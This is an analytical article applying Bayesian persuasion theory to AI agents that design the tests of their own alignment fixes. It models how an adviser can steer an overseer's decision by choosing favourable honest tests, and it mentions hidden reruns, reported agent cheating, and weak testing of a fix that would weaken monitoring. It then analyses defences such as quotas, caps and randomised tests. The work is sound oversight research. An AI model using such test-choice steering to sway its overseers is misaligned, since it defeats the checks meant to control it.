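# How an overseer can limit an AI adviser's power to choose favourable safety tests

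## How choosing the test can decide the verdict

AI agents now do part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. An agent can propose a change to a model's training meant to correct a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, then carry out the training and report how well the change worked. Whoever decides whether to adopt the fix relies on tests. If the agent also designs those tests, it can influence the decision even when it reports every result truthfully, because different honest tests of the same fix can lead to different decisions.

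At present, people mostly control the tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated opinion). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and trained small models with them. Experienced human researchers had offered ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human one, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs. Humans had picked the benchmarks, and the system hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents.

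Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and trying out ideas to designing evaluations. Their own results show why that design matters. They asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. On a small testbed, one of the agents' methods recovered 78% of the performance gap between training on the weak labels and training on correct ones. On a production model, the same method gained only half a point, which is within the noise, though the researchers suspect they applied it badly at that scale. Even so, an overseer who saw only the small test would judge the method much more favourably than one who saw only the large test.

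Plans for automating alignment work often put the agents in charge of the tests too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a plan in which agents design evaluations from an early stage and later invent new metrics. They point out that even tasks that look mechanical involve many judgement calls. An agent that does red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a transcript and how to present the results.

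The *adviser* is the AI that proposes a piece of work and designs the tests for it. The *overseer* is the person or body that makes a decision based on those tests. A *test*, or experiment, is a procedure in which the probability of each result depends on the truth, which here is whether the fix works. *Design power* is the adviser's ability to influence the decision by choosing the test, without lying about the result.

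### The persuasion model

Economists have a standard model of design power. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether one party can sway another, perfectly rational party just by controlling what evidence is produced. Their example is a prosecutor who must report every finding to the judge but may choose whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, recounts that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had already worked out the mathematics in 1966 for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, out of concern that American conduct in arms talks might reveal something about the American arsenal.

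The economics literature calls the adviser the "sender" and the overseer the "receiver". Both start with the same *prior*, the probability that the fix works before anyone has tested it. The adviser picks a test, and the overseer sees which test it picked, how often that test passes working fixes, and how often it passes failing ones. The overseer then sees the true result and uses Bayes' rule to calculate a *posterior*, the probability that the fix works given that result. It takes whichever decision has the higher expected payoff under the posterior. Nobody lies or hides anything, and the adviser need not know whether the fix works when it picks the test.

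Saying that an adviser "wants" adoption means only that it picks the test most likely to lead to adoption. Training could instil this habit without any plan behind it, for instance by rewarding proposals that people accept. Bowkis and colleagues expect problems even without deliberate sabotage, because the errors that remain after an agent is trained on human approval tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

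### A fix that works three times in ten

Suppose a proposed alignment fix works with probability 0.3. Adopting it is worth +1 to the overseer if it works and −1 if it does not, and rejecting it is worth 0. If the posterior probability that the fix works is *p*, the expected value of adopting it is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so the overseer adopts it when *p* is at least one half.

Without a test, the overseer has only the prior, a 30% chance that the fix works. Adopting it would yield 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the overseer rejects it and gets 0. A perfect test passes every working fix and no failing one, so the overseer adopts 30% of the time and expects to gain 0.30.

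An adviser that always wants adoption will instead choose the test that serves it best, which passes every working fix and 3/7 of the failing ones. Working fixes that pass make up 0.3 of all cases, and failing fixes that pass make up 0.7 × 3/7, which is also 0.3. The fix therefore passes 60% of the time, and a fix that passes has a 50% chance of working, which is just enough for the overseer to adopt it. The overseer's expected gain is 0, the same as with no test, because its gains from good adoptions and its losses from bad ones cancel.

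| Test | Failing fixes that pass | How often the overseer adopts | Chance that an adopted fix works | Overseer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | – | 0 |
| Perfect | none | 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Fairly good | 1 in 5 | 44% | 68% | 0.16 |
| Adviser's choice | 3 in 7 | 60% | 50% | 0 |

(All three tests pass every working fix.)

The adviser cannot raise the probability of adoption above 60%. Only 30% of fixes work, and the overseer adopts a fix that passes only if at least half of the passing fixes work, so at most 60% can pass. By the same reasoning, for any prior *p* below one half, the adviser passes a share *p*/(1 − *p*) of the failing fixes and obtains adoption with probability 2*p*. Once the prior reaches one half, the overseer adopts without evidence, and the adviser's best test is one that reveals nothing. At a prior of 0.6, for example, the overseer would gain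 0.6 from a perfect test but gains only 0.2 from this adviser's test, the same as from adopting without evidence.

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example faces the same numbers. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still convicts 60% of all defendants.

A pass leaves the overseer indifferent between adopting and rejecting the fix, and the usual version of the model assumes that it adopts. This assumption makes little difference. If the overseer instead rejected the fix when the odds were even, the adviser could pass 42% of failing fixes instead of 3/7 (about 43%). The posterior after a pass would then rise to just over one half, and adoption would fall only to 59.4%. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) proved that the handling of ties doesn't affect the adviser's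 payoff as long as every decision that is ever best for the overseer is the only best one at some belief. The running example meets that condition. The paper also gives a case that does not, in which a judge regards life imprisonment and the death penalty as equivalent, but the prosecutor would rather see an acquittal than an execution. If the judge breaks the tie towards execution, the prosecutor does best to produce no evidence.

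Later sections measure the defences on this scale, from 0 (the adviser's own choice of test) to 0.30 (a perfect test).

An overseer who asks about many fixes at once may still do no better than guessing from the prior. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, applied the model to a human who must answer a series of yes/no questions and a misaligned AI that wants as many "yes" answers as possible. If the questions are statistically independent, the human does no better with the AI's evidence than with the prior alone. If they are correlated, evidence on one question also bears on the others, so some useful information can get through, but Yachbes and Tardos proved that it closes at most half the gap between guessing from the prior and knowing every answer. For questions with a prior of 0.3, that is an improvement of at most 0.15 per question.

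### Informativeness, garbling and commitment

One test is *more informative* than another if adding noise to the first yields the second. The second is then called a *garbling* of the first. The adviser's test in the example is a garbling of the perfect test that keeps every pass and changes each fail to a pass with probability 3/7. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that a more informative test is at least as good for any decision-maker, whatever their payoffs.

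Many pairs of tests do not rank in this way. Compare the adviser's test with a strict one that passes half of the working fixes and none of the failing ones. Neither is a garbling of the other. For the overseer in the example, the strict test is worth 0.15 and the adviser's test is worth nothing. Now suppose the overseer loses 0.2 instead of 1 by adopting a failing fix. It would then adopt even without a test, for an expected value of 0.16. The strict test adds nothing, because even a fix that does not pass it is still worth adopting. The adviser's lenient test raises the expected value to 0.24, because it identifies some of the failing fixes for certain. An instruction to "use the more informative test" therefore identifies the better test only for some pairs. For the rest, the overseer has to work out how much it would lose from its own mistakes.

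Nobody can directly observe whether an advanced AI is aligned, so the idea of a perfect test needs a careful definition. Kamenica and Gentzkow define the truth as the result of the best test that anyone could run. The adviser's options are then all the garblings of that test, and the top of the scale is what that test would achieve, which may be less than 0.30. If it let through one in ten failing fixes, the top would be 0.23.

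*Commitment* means binding oneself to a rule or a test before the other side moves. In the basic model, only the adviser can commit. It chooses the test and cannot alter the result, and the overseer responds to what it sees. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) identifies this as the core difference from other theories of communication such as "cheap talk", in which the sender can say anything without penalty. An adviser limited to cheap talk would call every fix sound, and the overseer would ignore it and reject. Committing to a test that the fix can fail makes a pass informative and raises adoption from zero to 60%. The overseer's payoff is 0 in both cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the adviser gains at least as much with this commitment as it could under any other rules of communication, so the model gives an upper limit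 on what persuasion can achieve against an overseer who updates correctly.

The assumption that the adviser cannot tamper with the result has some basis in practice. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to US prosecutors, who must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and to clinical trials, whose designs are publicly registered before the first patient enrols. Chen and colleagues built a similar safeguard for the methods their agents proposed. Each agent had to write up its method before training, the system froze the text before any results arrived, and a monitoring model checked the text against the code.

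The adviser gains nothing by withholding the result of a test that the overseer knows about, because a sensible overseer treats silence as a fail. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that letting the adviser keep quiet does not change the outcome, provided the overseer knows which test was run and can verify whatever the adviser says. This protection disappears when the overseer does not know that the test took place.

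### When a biased adviser reveals everything

So far the adviser has wanted adoption whatever the truth. For other aims, its choice of test depends on how its payoff varies with the overseer's belief. This can be shown on a graph with the overseer's posterior on the horizontal axis and the adviser's expected payoff on the vertical axis. A test spreads the posterior out around the prior, but the average posterior, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal the prior. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. If the curve bends upwards (is convex), spreading beliefs out raises the adviser's average payoff, so the adviser chooses the most informative test available. If the curve bends downwards (is concave), spreading beliefs out lowers the average, so the adviser chooses a test that reveals nothing.

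In the running example, the adviser's payoff curve is a step, which is of neither kind. The payoff is 0 at any posterior below one half and 1 from there on. In such cases, the most the adviser can get is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff graph. Here that curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of zero to 1 at a belief of one half. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the adoption rate found above.

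Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed a lobbyist who pays for a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for society, while the lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of that policy, with weight α, and a fixed, extreme position. The choice of study affects the lobbyist's payoff only through a term equal to (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's estimate of the best policy. This term is convex when α is above one half, so the lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study, and concave when α is below one half, so the lobbyist commissions none. Perhaps surprisingly, the lobbyist's choice does not depend on how extreme the fixed position is.

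The running example has a similar threshold. Suppose that the adviser is *partially aligned*, meaning that it shares the overseer's payoffs but also gets a fixed bonus *b* from any adoption, whether or not the fix works. Adopting a failing fix is worth *b* − 1 to the adviser. If *b* is below 1, the adviser would rather see failing fixes rejected, so it picks the perfect test and the overseer gets the full 0.30. If *b* is above 1, it picks the 3/7 test and the overseer gets 0. An overseer who cannot tell a bonus of 0.9 from one of 1.1 therefore does not know whether it will get 0.30 or 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that closer alignment can lead to better or worse evidence. It can lead to worse evidence because an adviser whose preferences are closer to the overseer's may need less information to bring about the decision it likes.

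### The model in alignment, and what it leaves out

In *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist new to the field, presented the model to readers of LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. Tadepalli thought the result about curvature might help people learn from AI systems while limiting the danger of manipulation, and asked whether anyone had tried it.

Eric Neyman replied that it was probably the wrong framework, because people choose the AI's reward, so its trainers can penalise it heavily for withholding information. Neyman thinks the much bigger challenge is getting the AI to tell the truth, which the framework assumes it will do.

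The point about penalties is a good one when the AI already has the answer, but it is weaker when the AI designs tests. Such an adviser may not know whether its fix works, and it can disclose everything it has found without proposing a better test. To penalise that, the overseer would have to know that the better test existed. Yachbes and Tardos have since used the model for a single AI, and *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al., 2025) extends it to several AIs with different misaligned aims. If those aims vary enough, competition can serve the human about as well as one perfectly aligned adviser.

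Neyman is right that the basic model has no false reports. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models delegation to an AI of unknown alignment that can lie. In that model, a misaligned AI sends the same mix of messages as an aligned one would but lies about which cases are which, so its overall pattern of messages does not expose it. Lipnowski and colleagues changed the basic model less, giving the sender some chance of secretly altering the result. In cases like the running example, the standard answer survives as that chance shrinks towards zero. This is reassuring about rare tampering, but we can conclude little from it about frequent tampering.

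The model also assumes that the adviser hides no test runs. Chen and colleagues flagged 2.4% of their agents' methods for cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A single unreported second try at the 3/7 test would lower the overseer's expected gain from 0 to about −0.17. The basic model also assumes that the adviser starts out knowing no more than the overseer. If the adviser has already tried the fix in private, its choice of test may reveal some of what it learned.

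The overseer may not reason perfectly. Charlie Steiner, who also answered Tadepalli, doubted that the judge would still update by Bayes' rule in response to a real AI's moves. Bowkis and colleagues give grounds for the same doubt by arguing that much of alignment research consists of tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, including working out what a test result implies about a model's alignment. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, which their lobbying example does not predict. They list an audience that is not fully rational among the possible explanations.

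This omission matters most for the scale. A floor of 0 holds only for an overseer who sees the true result and updates correctly, since that overseer can always reject. An overseer who adopts after any pass, without asking how easy the test was, gives the adviser a reason to choose a test that everything passes, and has an expected loss of 0.40.

The overseer has several defences. It can commit in advance to a decision rule, such as a quota rule of the kind Su and colleagues studied. Under a quota rule, the overseer fixes how often it will take each decision and uses evidence only to choose which cases get which decision. It can also choose the tests itself or draw them at random, gather independent evidence, or limit the tests that the adviser may run. It can guard against hidden runs by requiring registration, which means recording each test and its analysis before the test begins. All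 of these defences can slow research, and there is also a case for leaving test design to the adviser.

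## The case for fixing the decision rule in advance

In the basic persuasion model, only the adviser can commit in advance. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a deal and the other can only accept or refuse. The adviser also has better information, but the paper attributes most of its leverage to proposing first. An overseer can take that advantage by announcing how it will decide before the adviser picks a test.

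In *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026) worked out which rule the overseer should announce. In their model, the overseer publicly commits to a rule that sets the chance of adoption for each test the adviser might pick and each possible result of that test. The adviser sees the rule and then picks a test from those it can run. The overseer knows the prior but not the adviser's aims or which tests are available.

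The overseer knows that the adviser is partially aligned, but the fixed bonus can be any size and can reward rejection instead of adoption.

### Two rules that work on a known adviser

Suppose for now that the overseer knows everything about the adviser. The bonus is 2, and the adviser can run either the perfect test or the lenient one that passes 3/7 of failing fixes. If the overseer makes whichever decision looks better after each result, the adviser picks the lenient test and the overseer gets 0.

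A *punitive rule* prevents this. The overseer names the best available test and threatens to make the decision the adviser likes least, here rejecting the fix, if the adviser runs any other. The adviser now gains nothing from the lenient test, so it runs the perfect test and the overseer gets the full 0.30. Bergemann and colleagues, who call this rule "shoot-the-agent", proved that it works on any partially aligned adviser whose aims and tests the overseer knows. *Ex-Ante Design of Persuasion Games* (Gao and Luo, 2023) uses similar threats in a model with several senders, where the worst available punishments determine what the receiver can achieve.

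A *quota rule* gives the overseer the same 0.30 without threats. The overseer announces that it will adopt 30% of the time, whichever test the adviser runs. After the perfect test, it adopts every fix that passes. The lenient test passes 60% of fixes, so the overseer adopts only half of those, chosen at random because it cannot tell them apart. The adviser's bonus is the same either way, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Only the payoff it shares with the overseer differs, at 0.30 with the perfect test and 0 with the lenient one. The adviser therefore picks the perfect test, whatever the size of the bonus.

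### Why punishment fails when the tests are unknown

The punitive rule depends on the overseer being right about which tests the adviser can run. Suppose the overseer demands a perfect test, but the adviser can run nothing better than the fairly good one that passes one in five failing fixes and is worth 0.16. Every test the adviser could run triggers the punishment, so the overseer rejects everything and gets 0.

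The outcome is worse if the adviser prefers rejection, because the overseer must then punish it by adopting the fix. An overseer that carries out this threat adopts every fix regardless of the evidence and loses 0.40 on average. The overseer also has to know which outcome the adviser prefers, since a threat of rejection would not deter an adviser that wants rejection.

Bergemann and colleagues apply this to AI agents. They compare the punitive rule to elaborate verification protocols that penalise any departure from a prescribed gold standard. They argue that such protocols are brittle because users rarely know exactly what a frontier model can do.

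A quota based on the same mistaken belief does less damage. With a quota of 30%, the overseer adopts about two thirds of the fixes that pass the fairly good test and gains 0.11 instead of a possible 0.16.

### Regret and its two parts

Bergemann and colleagues judge a rule by its *regret*, the gap between what the overseer gets and what it would have got if it had known the adviser's aims and available tests. With that knowledge, the overseer could always secure the value of the best available test, for example by setting the right quota. They look for the rule that minimises the largest possible regret across all partially aligned advisers and all sets of tests.

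Regret has two parts. *Decision loss* is what the overseer would lose by following its rule even if the adviser ran the best available test. *Agency loss* is the additional loss from the adviser running a worse test.

Deciding case by case removes all decision loss, because the overseer always makes the best use of the evidence it has, but it leaves the overseer fully exposed to agency loss. Suppose the adviser can run either the perfect test or no test, and strongly prefers rejection. It runs no test, the overseer rejects, and regret is 0.30. An adviser that strongly prefers adoption can cause the same regret by running the 3/7 test. This is the largest regret possible here, since it equals the value of perfect information.

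A quota, by contrast, removes all agency loss, because the adviser has no reason to avoid the best test, but it sometimes makes the overseer adopt too many or too few fixes. Bergemann and colleagues proved that a well-chosen quota has the lowest worst-case regret of any rule, including rules that accept a little of each loss.

### The best quota in the running example

If the overseer commits to adopting a share *q* of fixes, and the adviser may have no useful test, this quota can turn out too high or too low.

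If there is no evidence, the right decision is to reject every fix. The overseer still has to adopt a share *q* of untested fixes and loses 0.4 on each, so its regret is 0.4*q*.

It is too low if a good test passes more fixes than the quota allows. Consider a test that passes every working fix and some failing ones, so that a share *P* of all fixes pass. An overseer free to adopt every pass would gain 0.3 from the working fixes and lose *P* − 0.3 on the failing ones, for a total of 0.6 − *P*. Under the quota it can adopt only a fraction *q*/*P* of the passes, and it gets that fraction of the gain. Its regret is (0.6 − *P*)(1 − *q*/*P*). This is largest when *P* = √(0.6*q*), where it equals 0.6 + *q* − 2√(0.6*q*). (For quotas below 0.15 the worst case is the perfect test, with regret 0.3 − *q*.)

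Raising the quota increases the regret from adopting too much and reduces the regret from adopting too little. The best quota, *q* ≈ 0.225, makes the two equal at about 0.09. The most damaging test at that quota passes about 37% of fixes, including roughly one in ten of the failing ones.

The table compares the two rules. In each row, the adviser can run the named test or no test. The entries for case-by-case decisions assume an adviser that dislikes adoption strongly enough to run no test.

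| Best available test | Most the overseer could get | Deciding case by case | Quota of 22.5% | Regret under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Passes 3 in 7 failing fixes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 1 in 5 failing fixes | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Passes 1 in 10 failing fixes | 0.23 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Perfect | 0.30 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.075 |

The best quota rises with the prior probability that a fix works and with the benefit of a working fix. If only one fix in ten worked, the best quota would fall to about 5.6%, with a worst-case regret of 0.045, compared with 0.10 for deciding case by case.

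### Why no other rule does better

In the running example, no rule can have a worst-case regret below 0.09. The argument for this starts with how often any given rule adopts a fix when no test has been run.

If it adopts more than 22.5% of untested fixes, it loses more than 0.09 whenever the adviser has no test to offer.

If the rule adopts 22.5% of fixes or fewer, suppose the adviser can run the test that passes one in ten failing fixes. This test is worth 0.23. A rule that adopts at the same rate with and without the test adopts too few of the fixes that pass. It gains at most 0.14, so its regret is at least 0.09.

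The remaining possibility is a rule under which the overseer adopts at different rates with and without the test. Some adviser will then prefer to run no test. This will be one that dislikes adoption strongly enough if the test makes adoption more likely, or one that likes adoption strongly enough if the test makes it less likely. Either way, the overseer gets 0 or less when it could have had 0.23.

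The general proof uses the same reasoning. No other quota does better than the best one on all of the worst-case tests at once. To improve on the best quota, a rule must therefore adopt at different rates after different tests, which gives some adviser a reason to withhold the better test. Bergemann and colleagues also proved that the overseer gains nothing by asking the adviser to report its aims and available tests and then tailoring the rule to the answer.

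The last step of the argument works only if the overseer is unsure which way the adviser leans. If it knew the adviser could only lean towards adoption, it could safely reward good tests with more adoptions. For example, it could set each test's adoption rate equal to the test's worth: 30% for a perfect test, 16% for the fairly good one and zero for the 3/7 test. Its worst-case regret would be about 0.10, nearly as low as under the quota, and it would never lose by adopting untested fixes.

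Such a rule is difficult to use because the overseer has to know how informative each test is. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a user can log and audit an AI agent's evaluation pipeline (its prompts, sources, tools and scoring rubric) but typically cannot verify how informative it is. An overseer that applies a quota to a large batch of fixes only needs to rank them by the strength of the evidence, which is an advantage when the adviser understands the tests better than the overseer does.

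### What the quota buys and what it costs

Under the rule, the overseer adopts the 22 or so fixes with the best evidence from a batch of 100 similar ones. If the test is perfect, about 30 will prove sound, and the overseer will turn away seven or eight that it knows to work. The rule therefore slows research by rejecting up to a quarter of the good fixes and by making the overseer wait for a batch to build up, but the overseer doesn't have to run any tests of its own.

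Whether the overseer should commit to a quota in advance depends on how likely the adviser is to have a strong bias. Suppose every test is available. An overseer that decides case by case gets 0.30 from an adviser whose bonus is below 1 and nothing from one whose bonus is above 1. The quota gets 0.225 from both, so it does better on average if the chance of a bonus above 1 is more than one in four. An overseer that is certain a perfect test exists can set the quota at 30% and get the full 0.30 from either adviser.

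The hardest part of the rule to defend is that it requires the overseer to adopt 22 fixes even if there is no evidence for any of them. An overseer following pure max-min caution, which means choosing the rule with the best worst-case payoff, would set the quota at zero in the running example, adopt nothing and be sure of getting 0. Deciding case by case also guarantees at least 0, and sometimes yields more. The argument for a positive quota therefore depends on counting missed benefits as losses. That is reasonable for routine improvements, but much less so where a single bad adoption could do lasting harm.

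The quota also helps less when adopting a failing fix does more harm. If the loss from adopting one were 3 instead of 1, the best quota would fall to about 11%, and worst-case regret would be 0.19. Deciding case by case would still have a worst-case regret of 0.30, so the quota would remove about a third of it, compared with 70% in the original example.

A quota stated as a share also gives an adviser that controls what goes into the batch a new way to influence the outcome. The adviser could raise the number of adoptions from 22 to 45 by adding 100 worthless proposals to 100 serious ones. To prevent this, the overseer has to control which proposals count or fix the number of adoptions instead of the share.

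### A cap instead of a quota

A gentler commitment is a cap, which limits how often the overseer adopts but leaves it free to adopt less. Su and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee. Bob has written glowing references for two students and will not say which is better. When Alice tells him she can interview only one, he admits that Carol is a bit stronger. He would like both to get interviews, but if only one can, he prefers the stronger one.

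Su and colleagues proved that this works in general when there are two possible truths and two decisions. They assume partial alignment, meaning that for any given decision, the sender prefers the truth to match it. For example, an adviser whose fix is adopted would rather the fix worked. Under these conditions, a tighter constraint never hurts the receiver, as long as the receiver could still make the right decision every time under full information.

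In the running example, suppose the adviser has a bonus above 1 and can run any test. If the cap *c* is between 30% and 60%, the adviser passes every working fix and fills the remaining places with failing ones. The overseer gets 0.6 − *c*, which is 0 at a cap of 60%, 0.15 at 45%, and the full 0.30 at 30%. The overseer can still reject everything if the evidence is poor.

A cap on deployment can backfire when there are three possible truths. Su and colleagues give an example that can be read as a fix that is equally likely to be sound, partly sound or unsound, and an overseer that can deploy it, put it on trial or reject it. The adviser strongly favours deploying fixes that are sound or partly sound. Without a cap, it recommends deployment for both kinds without distinguishing them, so the overseer can at least identify and reject every unsound fix. If the overseer may deploy only half the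 time, the adviser can't get every partly sound fix deployed, so it mixes the remaining ones with half of the unsound fixes and recommends a trial for the whole group. The overseer can then no longer identify every unsound fix, and its payoff drops from 3 to 17/6, or about 2.83. This is a serious limitation because real decisions about alignment work often have more than two options.

A cap is also less robust than a quota when the adviser can run only some tests. Suppose it can choose between the 3/7 test and a strict test that passes half of the working fixes and no failing ones. Under a 30% cap, the strict test leads to adoption 15% of the time and the 3/7 test 30% of the time. An adviser with a bonus above 1 therefore picks the 3/7 test, and the overseer gets 0 instead of the 0.15 it would get from the strict test. Under the 22.5% quota, both tests lead to the same number of adoptions,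 so the adviser picks the strict one and the overseer gets about 0.10.

### Advisers whose aims depend on the truth

Both results assume that the adviser would prefer adopted fixes to work, or at least does not want them to fail. Bergemann and colleagues think this assumption suits an agent that was rewarded in training for agreeable or confident answers, because such a bias favours certain decisions whatever the truth. They add that some biases do not work this way, such as an incentive to misreport that is stronger in some situations than in others.

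If the adviser's aims can depend on the truth in any way, a quota is still optimal, but it has to be the one that suits the least informative test the adviser might run. In the running example, the adviser might run no test, so the quota is zero and worst-case regret returns to 0.30. Deciding case by case has the same worst-case regret and keeps the chance of a gain, so here the theorem gives the overseer no reason to commit to a quota in advance.

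For example, an adviser may want failing fixes to be adopted. Under the 22.5% quota, it can choose not to run a test, which leaves the overseer with a loss of 0.09. Under a 30% cap, it can choose a test where only half the fixes that pass actually work, which leaves the overseer with 0, the same as without a cap. Su and colleagues give a similar example with two truths and two decisions, in which a cap makes the receiver slightly worse off because the sender prefers the decision not to match the truth.

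The same problem arises if the adviser cares about one particular fix, such as one that would weaken its own monitoring. A quota limits how many fixes the overseer adopts but not which ones, so this adviser would test every other fix rigorously and give the one it wanted a weak test. Quotas therefore work much better against an adviser that wants approval in general than against one pursuing a hidden plan.

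If an adviser has no interest in whether fixes work, every test gives it the same payoff under a quota. Bergemann and colleagues' result then holds with the same quota if the adviser breaks ties in the overseer's favour, but if it breaks them against the overseer, the best quota is again the one for the least informative test. The overseer can therefore rely on the result only if the adviser has some stake in good decisions, however small.

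### Whether the overseer can keep to the rule

A commitment affects the adviser's choice of test only if the adviser expects the overseer to honour it. Once the results are in, the overseer has good reasons to break it. Rejecting seven or eight of 30 fixes looks wasteful if all 30 have passed a perfect test, and adopting 22 of 30 looks reckless if none has any evidence behind it. But an adviser that expects exceptions will choose its tests as if the overseer were deciding case by case.

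Su and colleagues raise the possibility that a receiver might claim a constraint it does not have in order to get better information. They leave this case to future work because the constraint then becomes private information that the receiver can misrepresent. The bluff would probably not work for long on an AI adviser, because a system trained on the overseer's past decisions would adapt to those decisions rather than to the announced constraint.

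Lin and colleagues note that moving first does not automatically bring an advantage in repeated dealings and that an explicit commitment device is needed. Real scarcity is probably the most convincing one. For example, Alice can interview only one student, and a laboratory may have enough computing power to build only 20 fixes into its next model. Where there is no natural limit, the overseer could give the final decision to someone with no authority to make exceptions. A quota is at least easier to maintain than a punitive rule, because the overseer never has to detect a forbidden test or carry out a threat.

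Small batches make it harder to keep to a quota. In Bergemann and colleagues' model the quota holds on average, so with a perfect test and a 30% quota the overseer adopts every fix that passes. An overseer that must adopt exactly 30 out of every 100 will sometimes find 25 working fixes and sometimes 35. It loses about 0.04 per fix to this chance variation. If it must adopt exactly three out of every ten, the loss rises to 0.11, more than a third of the value of the test.

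*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) studies this problem for agents who already know the truth about each case and must report it under a quota. If a doctor has to prescribe one of three drugs to each of 200 patients under a quota, at most 10% of the patients can be expected to get the wrong drug. With many patients and a quota that underestimates the need for one drug by a percentage point, fewer than 2% do. The paper also proves that no other scheme without payments can offer a better guarantee. Its agents do not design tests, so the figures do not transfer directly to an AI adviser, but they suggest that a quota can tolerate small errors in the estimated success rate if the batch is large. For a new kind of alignment fix, however, the overseer may have no good estimate of the success rate and only a few fixes to judge.

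### Caution applied after the evidence arrives

An overseer that cannot commit to a decision rule in advance might try to protect itself by being cautious afterwards. It could choose the decision with the best worst case across all the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows that this caution can make the overseer easier to steer.

In Rosenthal's model, a researcher chooses which features of a dataset to disclose to a policymaker. Everything disclosed is accurate, and the dataset is large enough that chance variation doesn't matter. The policymaker has no prior. It treats every situation consistent with the disclosed data as possible and judges each option by its worst case.

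The main example is a choice between treating everyone and treating no one. The figures below scale Rosenthal's data to 100 patients and show how many had a good outcome. Within each group, treated and untreated patients are comparable.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Group B | 5 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| Both groups | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

With the full data, the policymaker can see that nobody in group A does well, with or without treatment. In group B, half of the untreated patients do well but only a quarter of the treated ones do. Each group contains half of the patients, so the average outcome would be 0.25 if no one were treated and 0.125 if everyone were, and the policymaker decides not to treat.

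Suppose the researcher discloses only the bottom row. The policymaker no longer knows which kinds of patient received the treatment. The worst case for either option is that the patients who received it were the ones who stood to gain most from it, and everyone else would do badly under it. In these worst cases, the average outcome would be 0.05 without treatment and 0.10 with it. The policymaker therefore decides to treat, which is wrong, even though every figure it saw was correct.

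The researcher can get the same decision by hiding far less, disclosing everything except how the ten untreated patients in group B fared. The policymaker would then know that treatment yields 0.125 but would have to allow for the possibility that leaving patients untreated yields 0, and so would clearly favour treatment.

Rosenthal calls a decision problem *manipulable* if, whatever the truth, the researcher can produce any decision by choosing what to disclose. A problem is manipulable exactly when every option has the same worst possible outcome before any data arrive. The researcher then never needs to hide more than one dimension of the data, such as the split between good and bad outcomes among those ten patients. All choices between treatments in Rosenthal's standard model are manipulable, because any treatment might turn out to be useless. Knowing the researcher's aims doesn't help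 the policymaker, because the researcher can choose a disclosure that would serve those aims equally well in every situation consistent with the data.

The choice between adopting and rejecting a fix is not manipulable in this sense. Rejecting is always worth 0, while adopting could be worth as little as −1. An adviser can get a cautious overseer with no prior to adopt a fix only if adopting it would be worthwhile on the full data, but it can always get a rejection by hiding enough of the data. The overseer is more exposed when choosing between two fixes, either of which might be useless. This resembles the choice between treatments, and an adviser could steer it by leaving out one fix's results on one type of task.

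Part of the weakness comes from ignoring prior knowledge. A policymaker with a prior could ask why those ten results were missing and lower its estimate of the treatment. Timing also matters, because announcing a quota before the adviser chooses a test changes which test serves the adviser best. If the overseer becomes cautious only afterwards, the adviser can predict how it will react to each gap in the data and choose the most favourable gap.

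Rosenthal also considers a policymaker that minimises worst-case regret after seeing the data. The researcher can still steer it to any treatment if it has to choose one for everyone, but loses complete control if it can randomise. With two treatments, an even split between them can never have more than half of the largest possible regret, so the policymaker won't give everyone a treatment that might have the full amount. Policymakers seldom randomise, as Rosenthal notes, but an overseer with many similar fixes to judge can spread its decisions across them, as it does under a quota.

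## The case for letting the overseer choose or randomize the tests

A rule fixed in advance lets the adviser choose the tests but changes which ones it benefits from choosing. The overseer can also take over part of the choice. It can impose some stages of a trial and leave the others to the adviser, but it then has to know a good test to impose. It can instead draw the tests at random from a pool, which only requires that the pool contain enough good ones. It can also let the adviser test everything and then audit a random share of the cases, which requires a check the overseer trusts, but only for those few cases.

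### Imposing some stages of a trial

In drug trials that run over several phases, the US Food and Drug Administration determines some of the experiments and the company designs the rest. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) analyses how much experiments set in advance limit the party that designs the others. In the simplest version, the adviser designs a first test with two possible outcomes, each followed by a fixed test. The two fixed tests can differ, and both sides know them in advance. The overseer sees all the results and decides as in the running example.

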